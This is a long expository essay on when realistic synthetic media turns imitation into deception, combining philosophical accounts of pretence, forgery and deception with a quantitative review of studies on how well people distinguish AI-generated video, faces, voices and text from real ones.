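# When Realism Turns Imitation into Deception: Synthetic Media, Parody and AI Personas

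## What imitation, fidelity and deception mean

Imitation is making one thing look, sound or behave like another. Waxworks and stage impressions are imitations, and so is much *synthetic media*, meaning images, audio, video or text made or altered with AI. *Fidelity* is how closely an imitation matches what it imitates. A *deepfake* is synthetic media that falsely shows a real person or event, such as a video of a politician giving a speech that never took place. Most people accept impressions and parodies as harmless as long as everyone can see what they are. Much of the worry about deepfakes comes from the belief that harm begins when audiences can no longer tell an imitation from the real thing.

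Some definitions make deception part of what "deepfake" means. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reserves the term for AI-assisted media whose "perceptual plausibility is sufficiently high to create a credible false impression". *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) tabulates more than 150 published uses of the term and marks many of them as deceptive, even one about synthetic data on animals' emotions for training models. If deception is part of the meaning, a clearly captioned fake is not a deepfake, and the question of whether it does harm never comes up, whereas the plainer definition leaves that question open.

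### One clip in four versions

Suppose a satirist writes a short scene in which a town's mayor confesses to taking a bribe, though the real mayor has made no such confession. The satirist makes four versions. In the first, a felt puppet with the mayor's hairstyle speaks the lines. In the second, a human impressionist does. In the third, software lays the mayor's face over an actor's, and the edges flicker whenever the actor turns. The fourth is a synthetic video with no visible or audible flaws. The satirist posts the fourth version on a page well known for satire, with a caption identifying it as a joke, and other people then copy it elsewhere without the caption.

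The words are the same throughout. The page and the caption supply the *frame*, the setting that shows an audience how to take something. A *signal of artifice* is anything that shows an audience that a thing is artificial, such as the caption, the felt or the flicker. When strangers copy the clip without the page and caption, it loses its frame, even though the clip itself is unchanged.

### Pretending without deceiving

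The impressionist pretends to be the mayor, and pretending covers very different activities. In *What it is to pretend*, Langland-Hassan starts with a three-year-old who crawls about meowing, an unemployed man who dresses as a security guard to get into a bank vault, and Tom Hanks yelling at a volleyball during the filming of *Castaway*. Only the man at the bank is trying to give anyone a false belief. On Langland-Hassan's account, all three intend to make something act or function, at that moment, like something else, while believing that it is not that thing and will not become it. So the satirist who stitches the felt mayor starts pretending only when making the puppet speak.

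The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in 1958 that a pretender must be trying to make others believe something, in order to disguise what is really going on. Langland-Hassan objects that a child can pretend alone in a garden, and that a film has not failed if its audience leaves without any false beliefs. This objection looks decisive, though Austin's description fits the bank vault case well enough. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, Searle (1975) distinguishes two senses of "pretend". Someone who pretends to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service is deceiving, while someone who does so in a game of charades is giving a performance, with no intent to deceive.

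Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* gives an account of what the audience does in the harmless cases. The Philosophers' Magazine explains it with a game of mud pies, in which Jane puts three globs of mud into a cardboard box and, in the game, has put three pies in the oven. The mud is a *prop*, which *Prop Oriented Make-Believe, Metaphor, Fictionalism* (Walton, 2013) defines as a real object or state of affairs that makes a proposition "fictional", meaning true in the make-believe world. Novels, films and plays are props too, and their audience should imagine the propositions they make fictional.

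In the impressionist's sketch, the voice and gestures are props that make it true in the fiction that the mayor took a bribe. The audience imagines the confession, and may laugh or even feel some outrage, without believing that any confession took place. The impressionist, like any actor, deceives nobody because the performance neither creates a false belief nor is meant to. Even a brilliant performance only makes the imagining more vivid, without changing what the audience believes.

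It matters whether the audience knows it is watching a pretence. Langland-Hassan imagines an improvisation troupe that begins a performance in a subway car without telling the other riders. The troupe is doing theatre and deceiving people at once. Semeijn (2023), in *Common Belief and Make-believe*, notes that on Walton's account facts about props can affect what is fictional even when nobody knows them. Similarly, the copied video may still be a prop in the satirist's game even though a stranger who watches it is not playing. Searle thinks that the author's intention makes a text fiction, with the help of conventions that suspend the usual commitment to truth, and that no feature of the text itself marks it as fiction. On his view, a reader who did not know those conventions would take a novel for a series of lies. If that is true of prose, it should also be true of a flawless video, where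 nothing on the screen shows that it is an imitation.

### Forgery

Forgery adds a false claim about where a thing came from. In *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, Irvin (2007) adopts Michael Wreen's definition, on which a forged Vermeer is a painting that is not a Vermeer but that somebody represents as one in order to deceive. Copying alone is therefore not forgery. Artists have long copied paintings as an exercise, and the encyclopedia entry *Art, Authenticity in* points out that a reproduction in an art book does not purport to be the original. A person can also commit forgery without making anything, by attaching a false history to a work that someone else made innocently, as a stranger does by posting the satirist's video as leaked footage.

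Forgers do not need perfect fidelity either. Han van Meegeren's "Vermeers" of the 1930s passed as genuine, and even as superior examples. Irvin writes that now that people know the paintings are forgeries, they routinely notice the flaccid hands and inconsistent light sources. Irvin draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea that knowing a work is forged changes how people look at it. Van Meegeren's career suggests how much people can overlook before they know, since these faults were always visible.

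### What deceiving requires

Dictionaries define deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) finds this too broad, since it would include a white object that looks red in a certain light. It would also include a speaker who is accidentally ambiguous, such as Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and leaves him expecting C. S. Lewis. The traditional definition therefore requires the deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally, while knowing or believing it to be false. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) presents much the same analysis as the standard view, but philosophers have disputed nearly every part of the definition.

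Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intended. Many hold that it must, and use "mislead" as the wider word for causing false beliefs, on purpose or not. Others, including Chisholm and Feehan in a 1977 paper, allow that people can deceive without meaning to. The question is harder to settle for AI systems, because their intentions are also disputed. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception by its effects rather than by mental states. Under its definition, an AI system deceives when its signals lead a receiver to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system. This excludes a chatbot that misinforms people without benefiting from it. It is simplest to distinguish a broad sense of *deception*, which is causing someone to hold a false belief, from a strict sense, in which the deceiver must also intend to cause that belief.

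On the traditional view, an act counts as deception only if it fools someone, whereas a lie is still a lie even if nobody believes it. Unlike lying, deception doesn't require a statement. In Kant's example, a man packs a bag as though going on holiday, in order to catch a thief. A silent video can also deceive, and so can a true remark that implies something false.

Thomas Carson thinks a person can deceive someone without believing the claim is false, as long as they don't believe it is true. If Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in, convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her. Carson's view would also cover someone who posts the mayor's confession as real without caring whether it is.

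Chisholm and Feehan say that one can deceive by omission, by letting somebody acquire or keep a false belief, as adults do when they leave a child's belief in Santa Claus uncorrected. On their view, a satirist who watches the uncaptioned copy spread and deliberately lets people go on believing it is deceiving them. They also count cases in which one person merely stops another from learning a truth, say by hiding the newspaper page that reports an earthquake. Critics reply that this only keeps someone ignorant, which is different from causing a false belief. By that distinction, a viewer of an unlabelled clip is only ignorant if they form no opinion about whether it is genuine, but has a false belief if they conclude that the mayor confessed.

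A further amendment, which requires deceivers to work through evidence they themselves brought about for the purpose, seems too lenient for online copying. Under it, someone who writes a bogus book claiming to prove that there are vampires in England deceives its readers, but someone who merely gets a friend to read another author's bogus book does not. By that standard, a person who forwards the mayor video, knowing it is fake and hoping friends will believe it, deceives nobody. Removing the caption might count as making evidence, but passing on a copy that had already lost its caption would not.

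Without that amendment, the cases are fairly clear. The satirist intended no false belief and so deceives nobody in the strict sense, even if thousands come to believe the bribe happened. A copier who thinks the clip is real and shares it deceives only in the broad sense. A copier who knows it is fake and wants others to believe it deceives in both senses as soon as one person does.

### Three claims about harm

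The *realism claim* is that imitation becomes harmful when its audience can no longer tell that it is fake. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, reports a widespread inference of this kind: competent deepfakes are nearly indistinguishable from genuine recordings and may therefore mislead viewers, so they will eventually damage democratic procedures. The *signal claim* is that, however realistic the imitation, what matters is whether the audience receives and understands a true account of what it is seeing. The *independent-harm claim* is that some imitations harm or wrong people even when they deceive nobody.

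Writers often don't distinguish between how realistic an imitation is and whether it is labelled as one. The Blog of the APA's *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (2025) discusses companies such as Synthesia, whose customers choose an AI model of a real actor, supply a script and get a video of the actor's likeness speaking it. The post warns that as these likenesses grow more realistic, many viewers will think they are watching genuine recordings. It then turns immediately to the absence of disclosures, which leaves unclear whether the problem is the realism or the missing disclosure.

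The realism claim and the signal claim differ only if "tell" means tell by looking and listening. If reading a caption also counts, the realism claim becomes the signal claim. A stricter notion is the *realism threshold*, the level of fidelity at which an audience judges fakes to be fake no more often than it judges real items to be fake. Roughness, such as flickering edges in a video, is itself a signal of artifice. Higher fidelity removes that signal, so both claims predict that it will increase false belief. An experimenter has to vary the caption and the fidelity independently to distinguish the two claims.

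| Version of the clip | Expected if the realism claim is right | Expected if the signal claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rough face swap with caption | Little harm | Little harm |
| Rough face swap, no caption | Little harm | Harm wherever viewers miss the flicker or misread it |
| Flawless video with caption | Harm | Little harm among viewers who understand the caption |
| Flawless video, no caption | Harm | Harm |

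The uncaptioned rough swap and the captioned flawless video help distinguish the realism claim from the signal claim. A sharp rise in false belief near the realism threshold, with or without a caption, would support the realism claim. Crude fakes that fool many people, or flawless ones that fool nobody who has read the caption, would count against it and favour the signal claim. The signal claim would be weakened if viewers understood the caption but still believed the confession.

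The independent-harm claim needs different evidence because it concerns *known fakes*, whose audience has heard or worked out that they are fake. One solid case of a fake injuring the person shown, even though the whole audience knew it was fake, would establish the claim. To undermine it, a critic would have to show that such injuries disappear once everyone is informed, or that they result from someone having been fooled after all. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) describes a harm-based account, on which deepfakes are wrong when they cause or constitute harm, and clear notice of manipulation may protect the people shown. Evidence will not settle the whole matter, because two people could agree about every effect of the mayor video and still disagree about whether making it *wronged* the mayor. The independent-harm claim is only that false belief is not the whole problem, so it is compatible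 with either of its rivals.

### Gradual fidelity and vague lines

Fidelity rises by degrees, which may seem to rule out any moral threshold. Suppose the satirist makes a thousand versions between the rough face swap and the flawless video, each imperceptibly better than the last. This is a sorites series, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* describes as a finite ordering of values on the dimension that decides whether a word applies. One could argue that the roughest version, posted without a caption, is harmless, that one imperceptible improvement cannot make a harmless clip harmful, and that the flawless version is therefore harmless too. But if we start from the premise that the flawless version is harmful, the same reasoning makes the roughest version harmful too, and both conclusions cannot be right.

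*Drawing the Line*, a LibreTexts textbook page, describes the line-drawing fallacy as inferring that there is no difference because there is no definite line. Varzi's *Vagueness* (2003) gives the usual definition of a vague concept as one that has borderline cases. Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but no exact number of hairs divides the bald from the rest. Even the borderline zone has blurred edges. People are unsure when twilight begins, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness observes, yet day still differs from night.

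A little arithmetic shows how imperceptible steps can add up. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* compares two ways of modelling the word "tall". With a fixed threshold at 180 cm, the graph of who counts as tall is a single step. If the threshold instead varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the graph becomes a smooth S: a man of 175 cm counts as tall with a probability of about 16%, one of 180 cm with 50%, and one of 185 cm with about 84%. Viewers plausibly vary in the same way. Let *F* be the fidelity of a clip and *T* the fidelity at which a particular viewer stops spotting the fake. If *T* is normally distributed across the audience with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the share of viewers who cannot spot it is

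Φ((*F* − *μ*) / *σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In an audience of 100,000, a thousand small improvements that took this share from almost none to almost all would each add about a hundred people on average. The faulty premise was that one small step makes no difference. It makes a small one, and the total could be a town that believes its mayor took a bribe.

A line drawn on this curve would be vague but not arbitrary. Facts about viewers determine where the curve is steep, so a legislator who set the cut-off at felt puppets would be making a mistake. Choosing an exact point on the steep part is more like choosing a voting age. Captions raise the same issue, since their size and time on screen also vary by degree. Charles Sanders Peirce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguished doubt that comes from an interpreter's ignorance from doubt that arises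 because speakers' own habits of language are indeterminate. The mayor example involves both. Measurement can show how many people a clip fools, but the meaning of the word leaves partly open how many it must fool to count as "harmful".

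## How well people can tell synthetic media from real

To find out when people can no longer spot fakes, experimenters show them a mix of real and synthetic items and ask which are which. Abstracts and news reports often report only one percentage, such as the share of fakes that people caught. That number can be very misleading, because someone who answers "fake" every time catches every fake without being able to tell real items from synthetic ones.

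### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, avoids this problem by measuring two rates. When viewers are trying to spot fakes, the *hit rate* is the share of fakes they call fake, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of real items they call fake. The person who answers "fake" every time scores 100% on both.

The theory supposes that each item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. Impressions of real items vary along a bell curve, and so do impressions of fakes, whose curve usually sits somewhat higher on the scale. The viewer sets a cut-off and answers "fake" to anything above it. Lowering the cut-off catches more fakes and also flags more real items, but it doesn't move the two curves apart. The distance between their centres, counted in standard deviations, is the viewer's *sensitivity*, written d′ and read "d prime":

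d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A viewer who catches 84% of fakes and wrongly flags 16% of real items therefore has a d′ of about 1 − (−1), or 2. A viewer who flags fakes and real items at the same rate, whether 50% or 90%, has a d′ of 0, which marks the realism threshold. A negative d′ means that viewers call real items fake more often than they do actual fakes.

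*Response bias* is the viewer's leaning towards one answer whatever is on the screen. The usual measure is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

which is positive when viewers lean towards "real" and zero when they lean neither way. Both formulas are general: *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a neuroscience paper, applies them to noticing whether a stimulus is present at all.

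### A worked example from 2026

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) collected 271 real clips, each showing one person talking to a webcam, from a podium or in a studio. An AI model described each clip from four of its frames, and seven recent video generators turned the descriptions into 2,420 fakes. Three of the generators also worked by continuing the first frame of the real clip. Every clip lasted five seconds and had no sound.

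Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, then labelled 30 clips per session as real or fake. The volunteers weren't told that half the clips were fake, and they could replay each one up to ten times. Ten clips came from DF26, and the rest came from CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, two collections of mostly older manipulations such as face swaps. The experimenters gathered 232 sessions from an estimated 118 people.

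Viewers caught 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and recognised 76.0% of the real clips, so their false-alarm rate was 24.0%. That gives

d′ = z(0.526) − z(0.240) = 0.065 − (−0.706) ≈ 0.77,

and a response bias of about 0.32 towards "real". Balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates, is 64.3%. (The paper's own counts for the separate generators add up to 51.1% of fakes caught, which would lower d′ to about 0.73.)

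Viewers caught 52.6% of fakes and wrongly flagged 24% of real clips. Guessing at that rate would have caught only 24% of fakes, so Shykula and colleagues understate viewers' ability when they describe 52.6% as barely above chance and subtitle their paper "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". With the same sensitivity and no bias towards answering "real", these viewers would have judged about 65% of each kind correctly, which is poor but better than the 50% expected by chance.

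| Clips in the DF26 study | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.35 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.13 |
| DF26, all generators | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0, from text | 76.5% | 24.0% | 1.43 |
| Veo 3.1, from text | 47.5% | 24.0% | 0.64 |
| LTX 2.3, from text | 45.4% | 24.0% | 0.59 |
| Wan 2.2, from a picture | 33.6% | 24.0% | 0.28 |
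| LTX 2.3, from a picture | 25.2% | 24.0% | 0.04 |

Viewers flagged real clips at nearly the same rate in all three collections, so the drop in sensitivity on DF26 comes from the fakes. One generator, Lightricks' open-source model LTX 2.3, reached the threshold when it started from a real first frame. Viewers flagged those clips almost exactly as often as real ones. That result rests on 107 judgements, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 33%, but Shykula and colleagues are right that imperceptible fakes would produce a result like this. Software detected these clips comparatively easily, so they evidently still contained traces of synthesis that people could not see.

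The generators' quality ratings were a poor guide to how well their fakes fooled viewers. Shykula and colleagues list a text-to-video leaderboard score for each of the seven generators. Grok Imagine scored highest, and viewers caught its fakes most often. HunyuanVideo 1.5 scored lowest, but viewers caught 42.7% of its fakes, the lowest rate among videos made from text. A likely reason is that raters reward attractive videos, while a convincing fake has to look like real webcam footage, which isn't attractive.

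### When most clips are real

Half of the clips in that experiment were fake. A viewer scrolling through a feed where fakes are rarer has a harder problem, even with the same eyesight. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, set it out with Bayes' rule. If π is the proportion of videos that are fake, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the chance that a video is fake, given that the viewer thinks so, is

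Hπ / [Hπ + F(1 − π)].

If 1 video in 100 were fake, viewers with the DF26 rates would catch about 53 of the 100 fakes in a set of 10,000 videos and wrongly flag 2,376 of the 9,900 real ones. Only about 2% of the videos they called fake would be fake, compared with 69% if half of all videos were fake. Their "real" verdicts would be right 99.4% of the time, only slightly more often than the 99% they would get by calling every video real.

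People would probably stop flagging a quarter of everything they saw, but more caution would have limited benefit. With a d′ of 0.77, viewers who flagged only 1 real video in 100 would catch about 6 fakes in 100, and still only about 6% of their accusations would be correct. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and only higher sensitivity or evidence from outside the clip reduces both.

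Viewers usually aren't trying to catch fakes. Lewis and colleagues showed about 1,100 people in the UK an interview with the actor Tom Cruise, so that everyone knew how he looked and spoke, and then five short clips. One group saw five genuine clips, while another saw four of these and a skilled deepfake of Cruise with neutral content. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 32.9% of the group that had seen the deepfake said yes, compared with 34.1% of the group that had seen only genuine clips.

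Lewis and colleagues told a third group beforehand that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake and no other clip. The researchers conclude that a warning doesn't enable people to look closer and find the irregularities themselves. That seems a little too strong. Someone who judged each clip separately at the DF26 rates, correctly identifying 52.6% of deepfakes and 76% of genuine clips, would pass this test only about 18% of the time (0.526 × 0.76⁴), because they would have to judge all five clips correctly. Nearly half of the warned viewers selected more than one clip. Among those who selected only one, roughly two in five must have chosen correctly, compared with one in five by chance. The warning helped somewhat, though it also made people doubt genuine videos.

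### Video: the generator, the scene and the copy

The belief that people perform at chance owes much to *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers and 86,155 participants, with literature searches up to October 2024. Pooled accuracy was 57.3% for video, 53.2% for images, 62.1% for audio and 52.0% for text. *As good as chance* treats these results as chance performance because every confidence interval includes 50%. But the interval for audio runs from 38% to 83%, so it is consistent with considerable skill as well as none. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and found that accuracy varied widely and that differences in how researchers measured it made the results hard to compare.

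Later video experiments differ in ways that help explain the spread. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, showed 1,901 undergraduates 70 ten-second videos from a set of face manipulations released in 2020. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, had 20 reviewers judge real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies alongside fakes that nine generators made by continuing the first frame of a real clip. The reviewers could also answer "uncertain".

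Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, simulated the reposting of videos by compressing each clip up to 20 times, using settings measured on platforms such as TikTok and WhatsApp. They asked 212 students and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 of the resulting clips. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people without technical experience about 36 clips. These covered three uses of AI: making a video from text, animating a picture, and "outpainting", which extends the scene beyond the edges of existing footage.

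| Video fakes | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, face manipulations | 50% | 25% | 0.67 |
| Liang and colleagues, OmniWeaving | 75.8% | 22.8% | 1.45 |
| Liang and colleagues, LTX | 64.6% | 22.8% | 1.12 |
| Liang and colleagues, Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% | 22.8% | 0.51 |
| Liu and colleagues, reposted clips | 44.5% | 33.1% | 0.30 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, animated pictures | 79% | 36% | 1.16 |
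| Sarfraz and colleagues, outpainting | 49% | 36% | 0.33 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, video from text | 43% | 36% | 0.18 |

Comparing two of these experiments suggests that a model's fakes are harder to spot when they show a person talking than when they show a crisis. LTX, working from a real first frame, was at the threshold in the DF26 study, where its clips showed a person talking, but reviewers caught nearly two-thirds of its fakes in the crisis footage. Viewers caught 33.6% of the talking heads made by Wan 2.2, an open-source model from Alibaba, and about 67% of its crisis scenes. The experiments used different viewers and settings, and perhaps different versions of LTX, so the type of scene may not explain the whole difference. It plausibly matters, though, because a seated speaker barely moves in five seconds, while a flood or a battle gives a generator many more things to get wrong.

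Sarfraz and colleagues found that animated pictures were the easiest fakes to catch, but this does not necessarily contradict the DF26 study. Their animated pictures came from an older LTX model and their videos from text came from Google's Veo 3, so the technique and the quality of the model changed together. Their results also show that a high hit rate doesn't mean viewers can tell real from fake. Viewers caught 61% of outpainted natural scenery, more than in any other theme, but they also flagged 52% of the real scenery, which leaves a d′ of only about 0.23. The paper reports a general bias towards assuming that clips were synthetic, but across all themes viewers flagged about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones, or slightly under half of everything. The bias was specific to scenery, and even that finding is tentative because there were just two videos for each combination of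 technique and theme.

Compression plausibly removes the flaws that viewers rely on. Liu and colleagues also cropped some clips, changed playback speeds and included real footage with grain or unsteady autofocus, all of which should make judging harder. They point out that their viewers' accuracy of 54.7% is no better than calling every clip fake, since 12 of the 22 were. That comparison is fair for accuracy, but calling every clip fake would give a d′ of 0, and these viewers had a d′ of 0.30.

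People still do well on some videos. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 200 people, half on clips derived from YouTube and half on home recordings of everyday activities. The fakes among the home recordings were made with publicly available face-swapping tools. Average accuracy was 74% on the YouTube clips and 78% on the home recordings, well above that of the AI detectors in the same study. The satirist's flickering face swap of the mayor belongs with these fakes, while the flawless version belongs with LTX's talking heads.

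### Faces that look more real than real ones

The clearest cases of synthetic media that people mistake for real are among still images of faces. In 2023 Miller and colleagues used the term *AI hyperrealism* for the finding that viewers judged synthetic faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. The faces came from a generative adversarial network, a system in which one neural network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* summarises Miller and colleagues' explanation that synthetic faces seem more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones, and that people mistake these qualities for signs of a real person.

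Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that the effect was very small for faces from the same kind of generator. In a separate experiment, 2,203 undergraduates each rated 200 faces and judged 69% of the fakes and 67% of the real faces to be real, for a d′ of about −0.06. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, an October 2025 paper that used ChatGPT to make the images, reports a much stronger effect. In its first experiment, viewers labeled 20% of the synthetic faces and 38% of the real photographs as synthetic, for a d′ of about −0.5. "Indistinguishable" isn't quite the right word for this result, because viewers systematically told the two apart but labeled them wrongly.

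Newer generators don't always produce this effect. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 participants real faces and 20 synthetic ones, each for under three seconds. The synthetic faces were made with Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model like many current image generators. Participants judged about 74% of the real faces and about 43% of the synthetic ones to be real, and average d′ was 0.85. Those who said they relied on the smoothness of the skin were more accurate. *What you see is not what you get anymore* summarises a far larger study, in which 50,444 people judged portraits, full-length shots and group scenes, some real and some made with Firefly, Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. They correctly identified 76% of the synthetic pictures and 74% of the authentic ones, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.35.

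In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found 56.1% accuracy, which is above chance. People did better on real faces than on fakes, and results varied greatly from study to study. Faces may be especially hard for children. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, a small study from March 2026, 37 children correctly judged 54% of objects but only 43% of faces, which is reliably worse than guessing.

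### Voices and text

With cloned voices, listeners may also misjudge who is speaking. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, recorded 220 people and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. One group of listeners, who were not told that some voices might be artificial, judged whether pairs of clips had the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener judged them to be the same person in 83% of pairs, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different speakers with similar voices.

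Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or artificial. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, so d′ was about 0.73. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used the same company's cloning tool and found a d′ of only 0.10, which they could not distinguish from zero. The recordings probably explain the difference. Barrington and colleagues used ordinary audio, some of it spontaneous speech, and their listeners did better on longer and unscripted clips. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences read aloud, and they edited out breaths, clicks and background noise from both the human and artificial voices, which removed some of the evidence that the human voices were real.

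Their experiments also show that listeners' judgements depend on the other items in the test. Besides the clones, Lavan and colleagues used generic AI voices, which imitate nobody in particular and are much easier to spot. Listeners who heard 40 human recordings mixed with generic voices judged 81% of the human recordings to be human. Among listeners who heard the same recordings mixed with clones, the figure was 62%. In a third experiment, which included all three kinds, listeners judged 72% of the human voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices to be human.

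Lavan and colleagues found no overall hyperrealism for voices, though some clones sounded more real than the people they copied. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, an October 2025 paper on AI-generated mindfulness exercises, reports that people were more likely to rate unlabelled AI voices as human, and suggests that a calm synthetic voice may suit the setting. If so, what a voice is used for can also affect how real it must sound to pass as human.

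There is less evidence for text, at least outside conversations with chatbots. *As good as chance* gives a pooled figure of 52.0%. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms of AI-generated written content*, a small study from November 2025, let raters call a text human, AI or a mixture. Excluding the texts they called mixtures, raters took 10 of 13 AI texts for human and 13 of 18 human texts for AI. The sample is tiny, but it suggests accuracy below chance.

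### One threshold or many

People don't stop being able to tell synthetic media from real at any single level of fidelity. In 2025 and 2026 alone, experiments measured sensitivity (d′) from about −0.5 for faces generated by ChatGPT to about 1.4 for some generated video. Even within one medium, the threshold varies with the scene and with later changes to the file. The S-shaped curve for the share of viewers fooled by a clip still makes sense, but its midpoint has to be measured separately for each kind of material, using narrower categories than "video".

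Some of the spread also comes from how researchers choose their fakes. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues discarded faces with visible artefacts. Sarfraz and colleagues had designers make several candidates and kept the best. Liang and colleagues assembled 633 fakes, about 4% of those reviewed, that five reviewers in a row had called real. Deceivers also select their fakes, so testing only the best ones is a reasonable way to judge the danger from a determined deceiver. It is much less informative about the average synthetic clip, and a d′ of zero for one generator doesn't mean that every clip it makes will pass as real.

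Some people detect synthetic media better than others, but researchers have had little success predicting who will do well. In Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' video experiment, people who reasoned more analytically, used technology more heavily and felt less cheerful did slightly better, and the full set of traits explained about 10% of the variation. None of those traits helped with still images of faces. In Liu and colleagues' study, AI specialists did no better than undergraduates. Skill with one medium also doesn't seem to carry over to another. In Ivory and colleagues' study, sensitivity to fake faces explained only 2% of the variation in sensitivity to fake voices.

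Confidence did carry over from faces to voices, even though people judged voices barely better than chance and had no useful sense of when they were right. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study with videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, links overconfidence in spotting AI videos with intentions to share them.

Outside help raises performance, but it does not always improve people's ability to tell real from fake. *As good as chance* reports average accuracy of 65% with measures such as feedback, AI assistance or deliberately exaggerated fakes, and Stockner and colleagues found 62% in face experiments that tried to improve detection. Ivory and colleagues caution that some training only makes people more sceptical, so they catch more fakes but also label more real items as fake. Pooling judgements works better. When Postiglione and colleagues combined several people's ratings of each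 video, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, accuracy rose from 74% to 89% on one set and from 78% to 93% on the other. A clip can therefore be realistic enough to fool most individuals and still be detected from a group's combined ratings.

Whether people suspect a fake may matter as much as how well they can spot one. According to truth-default theory, which Ivory and colleagues use to explain why their participants leaned towards "real", people assume that what they see is authentic until something makes them doubt it. Nearly every experiment raises that doubt by asking participants whether the media is real, so the results probably overstate how well people detect fakes in ordinary viewing. The Cruise deepfake was equally realistic for everyone who saw it, but only viewers who expected a fake showed any sign of noticing it. The realism claim is about audiences that can no longer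 tell real from fake. Audiences that aren't looking for fakes reach that point much sooner, with fakes they could partly have detected if they had tried.

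## Whether realism or context makes a fake believed

Detection experiments measure whether people take a clip for a genuine recording, not whether they believe what it shows. Someone might take the mayor's confession for real footage but decide that the mayor was joking, or notice that the video is fake and still think that the mayor probably takes bribes. The realism claim depends on the assumption that people who can't see that a video is fake will believe its message. Experimenters can test that assumption by keeping the message the same while varying how realistic it looks or sounds.

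### Doubting the video, believing the message

In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) measured both steps in one experiment. They showed 802 Austrians a Facebook post with a short video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a real interview clip about Christian values in Europe, with an accurate caption. Everyone else read a caption with the false claim that von der Leyen had openly admitted that only Christian refugees from Ukraine were welcome. Their video was either the same interview clip, a version with remarks spliced in from other interviews, or a deepfake in which a voice imitator made the false claim outright. Participants then rated the post's credibility and how far they agreed that von der Leyen favours giving preference to Christian refugees.

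| Version of the post | Credibility (1–7) | Agreement with the false claim (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Real clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 |
| Real clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 |
| Spliced clip, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.73 | 4.01 |

(The paper prints 2.37 for the deepfake's credibility, but its overall average and confidence intervals fit 2.73, so two digits have probably changed places.)

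People found the deepfake the least credible of the four, yet those who saw it agreed with its message more than those who saw the accurate post, so doubting the video gave them little protection against its claim. The spliced clip had a similar effect. Weikmann and colleagues found no sign that credibility ratings explained the changes in belief. They suggest that seeing and hearing someone say the words leaves a memory that outlasts the doubt, but their experiment can't confirm this. Average agreement was close to the midpoint of the scale, so the typical viewer of a fake was unsure rather than convinced. The result also rests on a single question, and none of the fakes increased support for three other false statements about the EU more generally.

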